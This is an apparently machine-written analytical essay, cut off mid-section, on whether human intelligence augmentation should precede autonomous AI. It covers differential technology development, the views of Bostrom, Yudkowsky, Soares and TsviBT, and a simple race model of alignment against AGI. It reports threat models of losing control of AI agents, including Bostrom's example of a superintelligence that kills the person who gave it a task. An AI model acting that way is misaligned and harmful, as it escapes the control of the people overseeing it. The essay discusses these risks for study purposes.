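# Developing Human Augmentation Before Autonomous AI

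## What would it mean to develop human augmentation before autonomous AI?

Developing human augmentation before autonomous AI would mean making people better at thinking and deciding before anyone builds AI systems that match people at nearly all mental work and act on their own. The improvement could come from genetics, devices connected to the brain or AI that gives advice. Supporters of this proposal expect the arrival of autonomous AI to be dangerous, and they think more capable people would handle it better.

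The supporters ask for different things. In *New cause area* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, TsviBT argued that genetic methods of raising human intelligence should get more resources. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could end humanity, explain that they want smarter humans to work out how to make AI safe because they doubt that AI can do that work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favors AI that does not act as an agent. He warns that the push toward general-purpose agents risks an irreversible loss of human control, a view that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews alongside others. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the wish to strengthen human thought with computers to J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart in the early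 1960s.

### Autonomous AI and what could go wrong

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little human direction. For example, a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, issues the refund and writes back is an agent, while a program that only translates the complaint is not. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

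Researchers disagree about whether AGI has to be autonomous. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that AI able to do most cognitive work as well as humans would by implication be highly autonomous. The physicist Anthony Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties and sees the danger in systems that combine all three. The disagreement matters for the proposal because AI that only advises people is meant to be general and intelligent without being autonomous. This approach fails if capable systems become autonomous as a matter of course.

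Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Without it, people could lose control of a capable agent, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the agent operating outside anyone's control with no clear path back. At worst, this is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept, gives the example of a superintelligence that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked.

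### The forms of augmentation

Human augmentation covers any technology that makes people themselves, or people using it, better at thinking and deciding. The proposals fall into three families.

Human intelligence amplification raises a person's own cognitive ability, for example by genetic or neural means. In the most familiar case, a couple at a fertility clinic might choose which embryo to implant partly by its DNA. TsviBT uses "reprogenetics" to mean biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. "Strong" amplification means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points. Thirty points would lift someone with an average IQ above about 98% of the population.

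A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) imagine two such devices for a person who has trouble concentrating. One stimulates her brain to improve focus directly, and the other alerts her when her attention wanders. They count both as augmentation. Companies in the field mostly aim to treat patients. According to a column in Newsday, Carolina Aguilar, who runs the Barcelona brain-chip company INBRAIN, thinks the technology could one day augment intelligence but plans to concentrate on diseases such as Parkinson's before turning to healthy people.

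Decision support tools inform a choice but leave the choice and the action to a person, as when a driver checks a route planner and then picks a road. A more ambitious form is tool AI, which answers questions, makes predictions or carries out bounded tasks under human direction without pursuing goals of its own. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) makes this kind of support a design principle, under which AI should complement human judgment, creativity and empathy, and make up for human limits in memory, attention and data processing.

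These families improve people in different senses. Erler and Müller discuss a calculator, which helps its user get the right answer but arguably does not make her better at mathematics. Genetic and neural methods aim to improve the person's own ability. Decision support may leave that ability unchanged and improve only what the person and the tool achieve together, so its value depends on the quality of the advice and on whether the user can tell good advice from bad. But it is available immediately, whereas a child born after embryo selection takes about two decades to grow up.

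### Bostrom's idea of changing the sequence

The proposal applies the idea of differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that lower risk and slowing those that raise it, so that the safer ones arrive first. Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, as "differential technological development", as an alternative to bans. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, where a few violations do little harm, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere, where a single violation could be fatal.

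Bostrom added that governments and funders have some power over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over their order. He therefore proposed trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

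Bostrom may have given up on bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen responds to Bostrom's passage by comparing bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though a determined burglar can get past them. He adds that opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop. On this view, a ban is one of several ways to change how fast a technology develops, and belongs in the strategy.

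In his 2002 paper, Bostrom saw a strong initial case for pursuing intelligence augmentation as vigorously as possible, though he granted in a note that it could also make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions. In the same section he recommended developing superintelligence early, which may surprise readers who know his later warnings about AI. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that it could advise on policy and speed up defenses against dangerous nanotechnology. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that it might be important for superintelligence to come from uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), which nanotechnology would make much easier.

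The general argument is that if two risky technologies are both coming, and the early arrival of one would make the other safer but not the reverse, the helpful one should come first. The case for augmentation is that more capable people would make the arrival of AGI safer, while an unaligned superintelligence might leave nobody able to develop augmentation. This depends on whether more capable people really would make AGI safer, and Bostrom's own application of the argument, to superintelligence and nanotechnology, shows how easily such a premise can fail. Nielsen objects that if superintelligence helped the builders of nanotechnological weapons more than it helped the defenders, its early arrival would make matters worse.

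The exception for uploading also points to a complication called technology coupling. Because technologies depend on one another, progress in one can bring another forward whether or not anyone wants it. Anyone who speeds up augmentation therefore has to consider which other technologies might arrive sooner as a result.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission energy ahead of its more harmful rivals. They distinguish three ways one technology can lower the risk from another. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, a defensive technology reduces the danger without modifying it, and a substitute technology provides similar benefits with less risk.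 Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*: carbon-capture equipment at a fossil-fuel power plant is a safety technology, seat belts and airbags are defensive, and solar power is a substitute for coal.

For AI, alignment research is the clearest example of a safety technology, since it changes how the AI system behaves. Human intelligence amplification would lower the risk indirectly, through what the more intelligent people went on to do, for instance if they solved the alignment problem, so it is best understood as an input to safety technology. Brain-computer interfaces are defensive insofar as they would put people on a more equal footing with future superintelligent systems. Decision support is mainly a substitute for autonomous agents. A company that wants its contracts checked can have an AI system mark the doubtful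 clauses and leave a lawyer to negotiate, instead of handing the whole job to an agent. The same kind of system can also serve as a safety technology, and Casper and colleagues list the use of non-agentic AI as a guardrail for agents among their research priorities.

Each route can fail in a different way. A substitute has to deliver most of the benefits of the thing it replaces, or buyers will choose the riskier product. A defense has to be in place before the danger arrives. An input to safety research helps only if the people it produces choose to work on safety, and they might instead choose to build AI faster. Sandberg finds that the approach works best when the protective technology acts directly on the risk, and is less likely to work when the effects pass through several stages or the technology is general-purpose. Higher intelligence is very general-purpose, so by this standard an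 advisory system for a defined task is a better candidate for differential development than a broad rise in IQ, even if the rise in IQ would be the larger change.

### Three claims that need separate support

Writing on this subject often fails to separate the claims that augmentation is good, that someone should speed it up, and that someone should slow autonomous AI. A person can accept any one without the others. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* argues for augmentation as the right way to design and use AI, which is compatible with any view about timing. TsviBT goes further and holds that reprogenetics is morally good, likely feasible, and possible to speed up. In 2002, Bostrom wanted both faster augmentation and early superintelligence. Someone with no interest in augmentation might want AI slowed to give alignment researchers more time.

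Speeding up work on human augmentation may not be enough to make it arrive before AGI. Suppose that strong amplification is thirty years away and AGI ten. Doubling the pace of work on amplification would bring it to fifteen years, still five years after AGI. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, which ranks strong amplification among the best ways to reduce existential risk from AGI, says a very common objection is that AGI will probably arrive within a decade or two. In a comment on the LessWrong post *We have to upgrade*, a reader who had left a neuroscience doctorate for AI safety and had come to expect AGI within one to five years wrote that human enhancement and alignment research both need a delay in AI first. For people who expect AGI that soon, the plan depends on slowing AI.

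Speeding up a technology also takes less cooperation than slowing one down. As Sandberg points out, a single funder can get a protective technology started even if every other funder has wrongly rejected it, whereas holding back a risky technology requires every capable actor to abstain. New funding also tends to meet less resistance than a restriction. It is therefore easier to fund augmentation than to slow AI. But if augmentation would raise the risk, one mistaken funder with enough money could get it started just as easily.

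### Disagreement over which technologies lower risk

Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies into defensive and offensive reliably enough for the strategy to work. He reports that some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive because they may amplify human cognition, while others find them just as obviously offensive because a company or government could use them to influence or even dominate individuals. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can become a weapon when one group denies it to another. Nielsen thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk on balance, but he considers the general problem serious because funders already use the defensive category to decide what to support, and they could create more danger than they remove.

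Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting for safety is evidence for the objection, because it included superintelligence and surveillance. Nielsen suspects that few people would now include work on superintelligence, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He wonders whether the category follows whichever danger people are talking about, since around 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI.

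He does not reject the idea. Existing technologies, such as fire-retardant building materials or safer aircraft, are often reasonably easy to classify, and his doubts concern the long-run effects of new ones. One of his conclusions, which he calls partial, is that he should look for better concepts to serve the same purpose. The other is that caution is needed, so funders should regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work still lowers risk and get independent judgments from diverse sources, possibly including prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He also wants more historical study of technologies whose consequences surprised people.

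Sandberg is more hopeful. He argues that failing to predict some technologies does not make prediction impossible, and that it is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvement comes in small steps, or when adoption is slow. Sandbrink and colleagues also narrowed their claim. Their revised preprint presents differential technology development as one way to find policy options, which then need wider assessment. The journal version, published in 2024 under the new name *Risk-sensitive innovation*, refers to reducing specific risks. This is an improvement because the question of whether brain-computer interfaces are "safe" may have no answer, but one can ask whether they would make a loss of control over AI less likely, and then weigh any gain against the new danger of manipulation.

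Even so, Sandberg himself places human enhancement among the technologies whose overall value is unsettled or deeply contested, and notes that moral disagreement makes its effects hard to evaluate at all. A funder who wants to put augmentation first therefore needs an argument specific to the method and the risk, and should expect to revisit that argument.

### AI agents in late 2026

Autonomous AI in the weaker sense has already arrived. Casper and colleagues describe a sharp increase in the deployment and autonomy of agents during 2025, and in early 2026 the agent software OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open source projects in history. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December, the strongest agents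 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so their own staff may struggle to verify the oversight. Doubts about reliability and security still hold back adoption. Whether substantial augmentation can arrive before AGI is still an open question, and many of the people whose thinking it is meant to improve already work alongside agents.

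## Would more intelligent people lower the risk from AI or raise it?

More intelligent people would lower the risk from AI if they solved alignment, or brought AI under effective regulation, before anyone built AGI. They would raise the risk if they mostly helped build AGI sooner. Nobody has observed how a large increase in human intelligence affects a field of research, so both sides argue from what alignment and AI development seem to require, and from what very able people already choose to work on.

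Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, argued in one essay that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk from AI, and in a second, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collected all the reasons he could think of why it might raise the risk. He warns that many of these reasons do not reflect his own beliefs, though some give him real pause.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter researchers

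On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment is solvable in principle but may be beyond today's researchers. They also argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that people cannot yet tell a working solution from one that is merely appealing. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who regularly mistook attractive theories for knowledge of how to turn lead into gold. The alchemists' mistakes did little harm and later chemists could learn from them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failed attempt to align a superintelligence to leave nobody alive to learn from it.

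This is also why they doubt that AI could do the work. An AI system that could solve a problem the best human researchers can't solve would have to be capable enough to be dangerous. And people who can't recognize a correct solution can't train an AI system to find one or check its proposals.

They have in mind researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could observe its effect on satellite clocks. They suggest that such researchers might notice when they were rationalizing, and might reach the point where an idea they expected to work did work. These people would still make mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident.

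The example supports the claim about insight better than the claim about overconfidence. Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that did not succeed, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that scientists cling to favorite theories. Their claim concerns people beyond Einstein's level, so no past case can confirm or refute it. But the plan depends on it, because a brilliant researcher who is as easily fooled as an alchemist would produce solutions that are more appealing but no more likely to work.

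Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because a modestly smarter human would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI system may have goals quite unlike a person's. They add that the researchers would not have to become superintelligent, only capable enough to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. Human motives should be compared with those of an AI system that nobody knows how to align, so the argument can hold even if a sceptic objects that people are often not very nice and set a low standard.

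The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Don't worry about superintelligence* that it is rational to assume humanity will solve the problem of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. If he is right, human enhancement is not needed to solve that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want more investment in enhancement as one of several options to pursue after a halt to frontier AI development, but they are very uncertain whether it would work in practice.

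### Bostrom on speed and preparation

Smarter people would presumably speed up AI development as well as alignment research, leaving fewer years to prepare. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom addressed this by distinguishing two kinds of risk.

A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a hundred. A step risk comes with a transition from one situation to another, and does not depend in any simple way on how long the transition takes. In Bostrom's example, running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thought the creation of superintelligence could be a step risk, at least if it happened quickly.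 The danger would then depend mainly on how well people had prepared.

On this view, delay prolongs exposure to state risks but gives people time to prepare. Bostrom judged that a pause of a decade at the world's present stage would add very little risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarizes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of another civilization, so some step between the birth of a star and a civilization that spreads through space must be very hard to pass. If that step lies ahead of humanity, something other than AI probably causes the failure, since a superintelligence that took over would presumably spread and become visible itself. In that case the period before AI is more dangerous than Bostrom thought, and anything that shortens it, including amplification, looks better.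 Readers replied that an AI system might destroy its makers without spreading through space, and that the hard step may lie in the past. The objection is too speculative to overturn Bostrom's estimate, but it shows that the estimate is an assumption.

The harm from delay also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's 2014 analysis of timing mostly gave future people the same weight as present ones. His recent working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a mathematical case for cautious acceleration, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026). The working paper focuses on people who already exist, many of whom would die of ordinary causes during a long wait.

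Amplification would leave less time to prepare for AI, but the people preparing would be more capable. Bostrom imagined a device that speeds up everything. It would change nothing, because every event would still happen in the same order. Amplification can therefore affect the outcome only by speeding up some kinds of work more than others.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on the kind of preparation needed. Bostrom imagined a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. To prepare for it, countries would have to learn to live in peace, which might take generations of experience however clever people were. Amplification would then bring the weapon sooner and leave countries less time to learn. He thought the control problem was different because it calls for foresight and theory, and nobody can gain experience of a superintelligence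 before one exists. If superintelligence arrives sooner only because people think faster, they will have done the same amount of thinking by then.

He gave two reasons to expect that more capable people would have done more of this work on the control problem. First, solving that problem may depend especially on exceptional ability, whereas AI developers can get far by trial and error. Second, it takes foresight to see why the problem matters, so more capable people are more likely to work on it. They would also be available at the critical moment to carry out the best solution and improvise whatever was missing. He tentatively concluded that cognitive enhancement is desirable as far as this risk is concerned.

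*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a diagram of the book's reasoning, shows that Bostrom's principle of differential technological development supports arguments both for and against enhancement. The principle counts against enhancement insofar as enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence, and in favor insofar as it prepares people for the control problem.

Events since 2014 have weakened Bostrom's first reason somewhat. Alignment researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on, so they rely more on trial and error than he expected. They may still need exceptional theoretical ability if, as TsviBT suggests in his second essay, most of the important problems will appear only in AGI.

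### Three more arguments for amplification

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, TsviBT uses the reversal test to argue that raising human intelligence would probably reduce the risk from AI. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised the test to expose a bias toward the way things are. Someone who opposes raising a quantity has to say whether lowering it would be better. If lowering it would also be worse, the present level must be the best one, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless there is some reason for it. TsviBT argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it is implausible that today's level of intelligence happens to be the safest.

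TsviBT gives a good answer to the test in his second essay. Laws, schools and habits of public debate have adapted to people as they are. A large, fast change in intelligence in either direction could disrupt them, including whatever ability they have to restrain dangerous technologies. This would explain, without relying on coincidence, why the present level of intelligence might be safer than a higher or lower one. But the answer depends more on the speed of the change than on intelligence, so it is weaker against a gradual change that gives institutions time to adapt.

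TsviBT also argues that it generally takes more knowledge to help than to harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. In addition, people who want to build AGI of any kind can fail many times and learn from each failure, whereas people who want to build it safely may have to succeed the first time. They would have to rely on theory instead of experience, so TsviBT expects new ideas, and the people able to produce them, to help the safe project more than the reckless one.

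This argument works if alignment still needs difficult new ideas and AGI does not. If AGI also needs new ideas, more intelligent people will find those too. They can even test them, since they can try again after each failed attempt to build AGI.

TsviBT argues that the abundance more intelligent people could create would lower the risk from AI. People want AGI largely because they hope it will cure diseases, advance science and make goods cheaper. If millions of unusually able people were already doing these things, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI, and companies would find it harder to justify the gamble to the public. A richer society would also have more resources to monitor AI development and negotiate treaties, and its members would be more able to care about the long term. As evidence, he cites several centuries in which people became healthier, freer and less warlike as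 they became richer.

That evidence supports only half of the argument, because the same centuries also produced nuclear weapons and AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) begins from the prominent claim that technological progress has historically increased the risk of existential catastrophe. Abundance also does little to reduce rivalry. A government that wants AGI because another government might get it first will still want it when its citizens are healthy and rich.

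### Would smarter people see the danger?

Bostrom and TsviBT both expect more intelligent people to take the risk from AI more seriously. TsviBT compares this to the early days of a pandemic, when someone used to exponential growth can look at the first thousand cases and know how soon to worry. Most leaders of AI research do not want to die, so he expects that those who understood the danger clearly enough would stop. He grants that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. AI researchers can now dismiss critics as people who do not understand the technology. He thinks that would be harder if a large group of obviously more capable and better informed people almost all said that nobody should build AGI.

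A reader of the second essay challenged this with a rough count. The reader estimated, after a correction from TsviBT lowered the figure, that several million people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them work on the existential risk from AI. Ten years ago, one could have explained this by saying that they had never thought about the risk. The reader concluded that strategic judgment has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, amplification would create new strategic problems without making people better at handling them.

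TsviBT replied that strategic judgment probably requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence would then help people who already have those traits, while people who lack them could compensate only with a lot of extra intelligence. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes part of the objection. If only a small share of enhanced people have the other traits, most of the added ability will be used for the same things people use their ability for now.

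### "Red" and "Blue" AI research

To work out which kind of AGI research more intelligent people would do, TsviBT places this research on a rough scale from "Red", which means using large training runs to scale up ideas that already work, to "Blue", which means looking for new ideas. He thinks Red research is more likely at any given moment to set off a runaway improvement in AI, while Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

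Blue research would probably gain the most from amplification. Extra intelligence speeds up work most when progress is limited by a lack of difficult ideas, and less when it is limited by money, routine labor or official approval. Very intelligent people also tend to like technical puzzles they can tackle alone. Blue research is spread across many small, separate groups, so more capable people might make quick gains by connecting what those groups know.

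Blue research is also harder to regulate. A large training run needs a data center, and inspectors can detect its energy use, heat and chips, but a Blue researcher may need only an ordinary computer and some colleagues to talk to. Regulators would struggle even to define which ideas they wanted to stop.

Red research would gain less directly, but it offers money and status. Children born with higher intelligence would grow up hearing both warnings about AI and what AI companies pay. TsviBT notes that Red research has grown quickly while such warnings were already common, so warnings alone will probably not keep able people away. Amplification might also speed up AI before any enhanced person reached adulthood. Companies could rush to finish AGI before enhanced people replaced or stopped them, and governments could do the same if a rival had an enhancement program it would not share.

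TsviBT replies in his first essay that the objection describes an existing problem. If society reliably steers its most able people into dangerous work, that is already a central source of risk, and correcting it may take more intelligence than people have. This is a good reason to work on the problem but a weaker reason to amplify intelligence, because the enhanced people would be choosing careers before the problem was fixed.

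The conditions that would give amplification time to work also make it more likely to speed up AGI, which is a further difficulty for the plan. If scaling up existing methods is enough for AGI, more intelligent people would add little to the speed of AI development and could add a lot to alignment, but AGI would probably arrive before they grew up. If AGI instead requires new ideas, there might be time for amplification, but enhanced people would be good at finding those ideas.

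### Would regulation and alignment keep up?

Higher intelligence may do little to help regulate AI. TsviBT's second essay describes the work as largely explaining the danger to one person after another, waiting while they come to terms with it, and negotiating rules among officials who have other concerns. Most of the people involved are already alive and would not become more intelligent. New talent might also help lobbyists for AI companies more than it helps their opponents. Regulation could fail suddenly, because governments often lose control of an activity once evasion becomes easy enough, as has happened with pirated films and some kinds of tax. Faster AI research could pass that point while regulators still worked at their old speed.

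However, TsviBT argued in the first essay that wide access to amplification would strengthen the majority, who do not want anyone to build dangerous AI. If everyone becomes more capable, the majority also gets better at detecting and restraining the few who try. This is plausible for Red research, where the few need data centers that others can find, but much less plausible for Blue research.

Added intelligence might also help alignment less than it helps AI development. AI developers can try many ideas, see immediately which work and combine the successes, so many people can contribute in parallel. Progress in alignment often means discovering why a whole class of solutions will fail. TsviBT compares it to P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that several general strategies cannot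 settle the question, and anyone who doesn't know those results will probably waste time on a strategy that cannot work. He adds that alignment requires patience, humility and the ability to find flaws in one's own reasoning, which depend less on IQ than technical skill does.

TsviBT's view seems to contradict that of Bostrom, who expected greater intelligence to benefit work on the control problem more than AI development. Both could be right if the effect depends on the size of the gain. TsviBT accepts that alignment would benefit greatly from more people of extremely high intelligence, but he doubts that it would benefit especially from more moderately intelligent people, whereas AI development would benefit from both. If so, a small rise in intelligence across a whole population could increase the risk from AI, even if a very large rise for some people would reduce it.

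### Capability without moral improvement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a broader objection in 2008. As *The perils of failing to enhance* (Fenton, 2010) summarizes their view, cognitive enhancement by drugs or genetic engineering would speed up science, and a morally corrupt minority could use the results to cause enormous harm. They expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to destroy the world in this century, for example with biological weapons, whereas only a few states could in the middle of the twentieth. Even if almost all of these people are decent, a single exception would be enough to cause the catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral enhancement, meaning biological methods of making people more altruistic or just, is the more urgent task.

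Other philosophers have replied that putting moral enhancement first would defeat its own purpose. Fenton points out that nobody yet knows how to make people more moral by biological means, and that cognitive enhancement would probably help the research needed to find out. John Harris objects that the policy would delay progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend his objection, arguing that the policy would delay moral enhancement too. In a reply, *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon challenge the idea that the two kinds of enhancement are separate, arguing that thinking well already requires certain moral goods. Harris goes furthest, holding that better thinking is largely enough to make people behave better. Critics usually answer him that people often know what is right but do something else.

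These replies make a strong case against stopping cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready. But the danger Persson and Savulescu describe remains, because even if moral enhancement needs more scientific progress, that progress could arm dangerous people first.

TsviBT restates the worry with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Human intelligence amplification could similarly raise intelligence without a matching gain in wisdom, because IQ is fairly easy to measure, while wisdom is hard to measure and therefore hard to increase. He replies that judgment and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks and that good values depend partly on understanding, so higher intelligence should help with them to some extent. The worry remains serious if higher intelligence helps people build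 technology more than it improves their judgment and values.

### Changed values and concentrated power

Enhanced people might also want different things from everyone else. The enhancement method could change their interests directly, for instance if it strengthened some mental abilities but weakened others. Their upbringing could also change what they want, because parents, teachers and friends might be less able to pass on values to a child who thinks very differently from them. Enhanced people who were persecuted might become hostile or reckless. TsviBT adds that the first users may be unusual, since parents who ignore strong social disapproval of enhancement may also tend to push their children toward reckless technology.

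A small group of enhanced people could be dangerous even if their values were ordinary. They might talk mostly to one another and make the same mistakes. Other people might trust them too much, and they might use that trust to get permission to build AGI. They could also take power for themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it entirely reasonable to fear that enhanced people would grab power. They think the problem is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic from the start, the enhancement is slow, and everyone works in an institution with good incentives. They consider managing it much easier than controlling a superintelligence whose motives nobody understands.

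Their safeguards suit adults better than embryos. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow into an altruistic person, but an institution could screen enhanced adults before hiring them. TsviBT thinks that restricting enhancement to people of good character would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, so he assumes it will be open to everyone. Open access reduces the danger of a power grab by a few, but it makes it more likely that some enhanced people will be the dangerous minority that Persson and Savulescu fear. No access rule avoids both problems, so the better choice depends on whether enhanced people could do more damage as a united group or as scattered individuals.

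### A simple model of the race

A little arithmetic shows how large the advantage for alignment would have to be. Suppose that alignment needs A years of work at today's pace and AGI needs C years. Amplification speeds up alignment by a factor a and AGI by a factor c. Alignment then takes A/a years and AGI takes C/c years, so alignment comes first only if

A/a < C/c, which is the same as a/c > A/C.

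With A = 40 and C = 20, A/C is 2, so amplification has to speed up alignment more than twice as much as it speeds up AGI.

| Speed-up of alignment (a) | Speed-up of AGI (c) | Years to alignment | Years to AGI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 20 | AGI first by 20 years |
| 1.25 | 2 | 32 | 10 | AGI first by 22 years |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 10 | AGI first by 10 years |
| 3 | 2 | 13.3 | 10 | AGI first by 3.3 years |
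| 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 10 | Alignment first by 2 years |

Speeding up alignment and AGI research equally never changes which finishes first, for the same reason that Bostrom's imaginary device changes nothing. Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018) quotes one of the best-known estimates of the value of enhancement, Bostrom's calculation that a 1% improvement in the mental performance of 10 million scientists would speed up science about as much as 100,000 new scientists. That would greatly benefit medicine or physics. But if the improvement is the same in every field, a and c both equal 1.01, and it doesn't affect whether alignment or AGI comes first.

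Speeding up AGI development and alignment research equally shortens the gap between them. If both go twice as fast, AGI arrives 10 years before alignment is ready instead of 20. If governments could hold AGI back until alignment was ready, they would have to do so for half as long.

The table assumes that amplification takes effect today. If it takes effect after T years, the remaining work is A − T and C − T, and a/c has to exceed (A − T)/(C − T). With the same figures and a wait of 10 years, alignment has 30 years of work left and AGI has 10, so the required ratio rises from 2 to 3. With a wait of 15 years, it is 5. Whenever alignment is the longer task, the required ratio rises with each year of waiting.

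For people who are optimistic about alignment, the condition is reversed. If alignment needs only 10 years and AGI needs 20, alignment is already on course to come first. Amplification would then make AGI arrive first if it sped up AGI more than twice as much as alignment.

Nobody knows A or C, so it may be more realistic to use probabilities. Suppose that A/C is equally likely to be 0.8, 1.5 or 3. Without amplification, alignment comes first in one of these three cases. If amplification makes a/c equal to 2, alignment comes first in two of them, and if it makes a/c equal to 0.7, in none. To be worthwhile on these assumptions, amplification has to help alignment more than it helps AGI, but it does not have to reach any particular threshold.

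The model treats alignment and AGI as separate projects, but TsviBT doubts that they are. Building an aligned AGI probably requires solving most of the same technical problems as building any other AGI, and then doing the alignment work as well. If that extra work would take B years without amplification and has to come afterward, an aligned AGI arrives after C/c + B/a years, always later than an unsafe one could, at C/c. Amplification alone then can't make the aligned AGI arrive first, but it can shorten the period in which people are able to build an unsafe AGI and have to refrain. With B = 20, speeding up alignment by a factor of 4 cuts that period from 20 years to 5.

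### Evidence that would bear on the ratio

No one has measured a/c, and no one can measure it directly until strongly enhanced people exist. But researchers can study several of the assumptions behind it.

Bostrom's argument requires exceptional ability to matter more in theoretical work than in experimental work. Historians and economists could test this by comparing how much of the progress in different fields came from a very small number of people. A much larger share in theoretical fields would support a high ratio, provided that alignment resembles those fields and building AGI does not.

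Career choices are easier to observe. Researchers could follow mathematically gifted students and count how many go into AI development, alignment, policy or unrelated work. They could then check whether the most gifted choose differently from the rest, and whether choices change as warnings about AI spread. The recent growth of Red research is unfavorable evidence on this point, though it mostly reflects people of high but not exceptional ability and the salaries they are offered.

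Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about recognizing a real solution can also be tested. An experimenter could give researchers a set of proposals, some with hidden flaws known to the experimenter, and ask how confident they are in each. If the most able participants were much better at matching their confidence to whether each proposal was sound, this would suggest that further gains in intelligence would help. If they were only better at defending flawed proposals, this would count heavily against the plan.

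People already use AI to help with both AI development and alignment, which allows an indirect comparison. If AI assistance has sped up AI development far more than alignment, greater human intelligence might do the same. The comparison is imperfect because AI systems have different strengths from people and are especially useful for work whose results a computer can check. That kind of work is more common in AI development than in the parts of alignment that worry Yudkowsky and Soares most.

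## How much could biology raise human intelligence, and how soon?

Parents who use the genetic tests now on sale to choose among embryos can expect to raise a child's IQ by roughly 3 to 7 points, far less than the 30 to 50 points of strong amplification. Larger gains depend on reproductive techniques that have not yet worked in people, and children born from them would take about two decades to grow up. Drugs and brain stimulation act immediately, but their measured benefits are even smaller.

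### Polygenic scores and embryo selection

A fault in a single gene can cause a disease. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, gives the example of sickle cell anemia, which develops in people whose HBB genes contain a specific mutation, so a test gives a clear answer. By contrast, thousands of DNA variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and upbringing, health and chance matter too.

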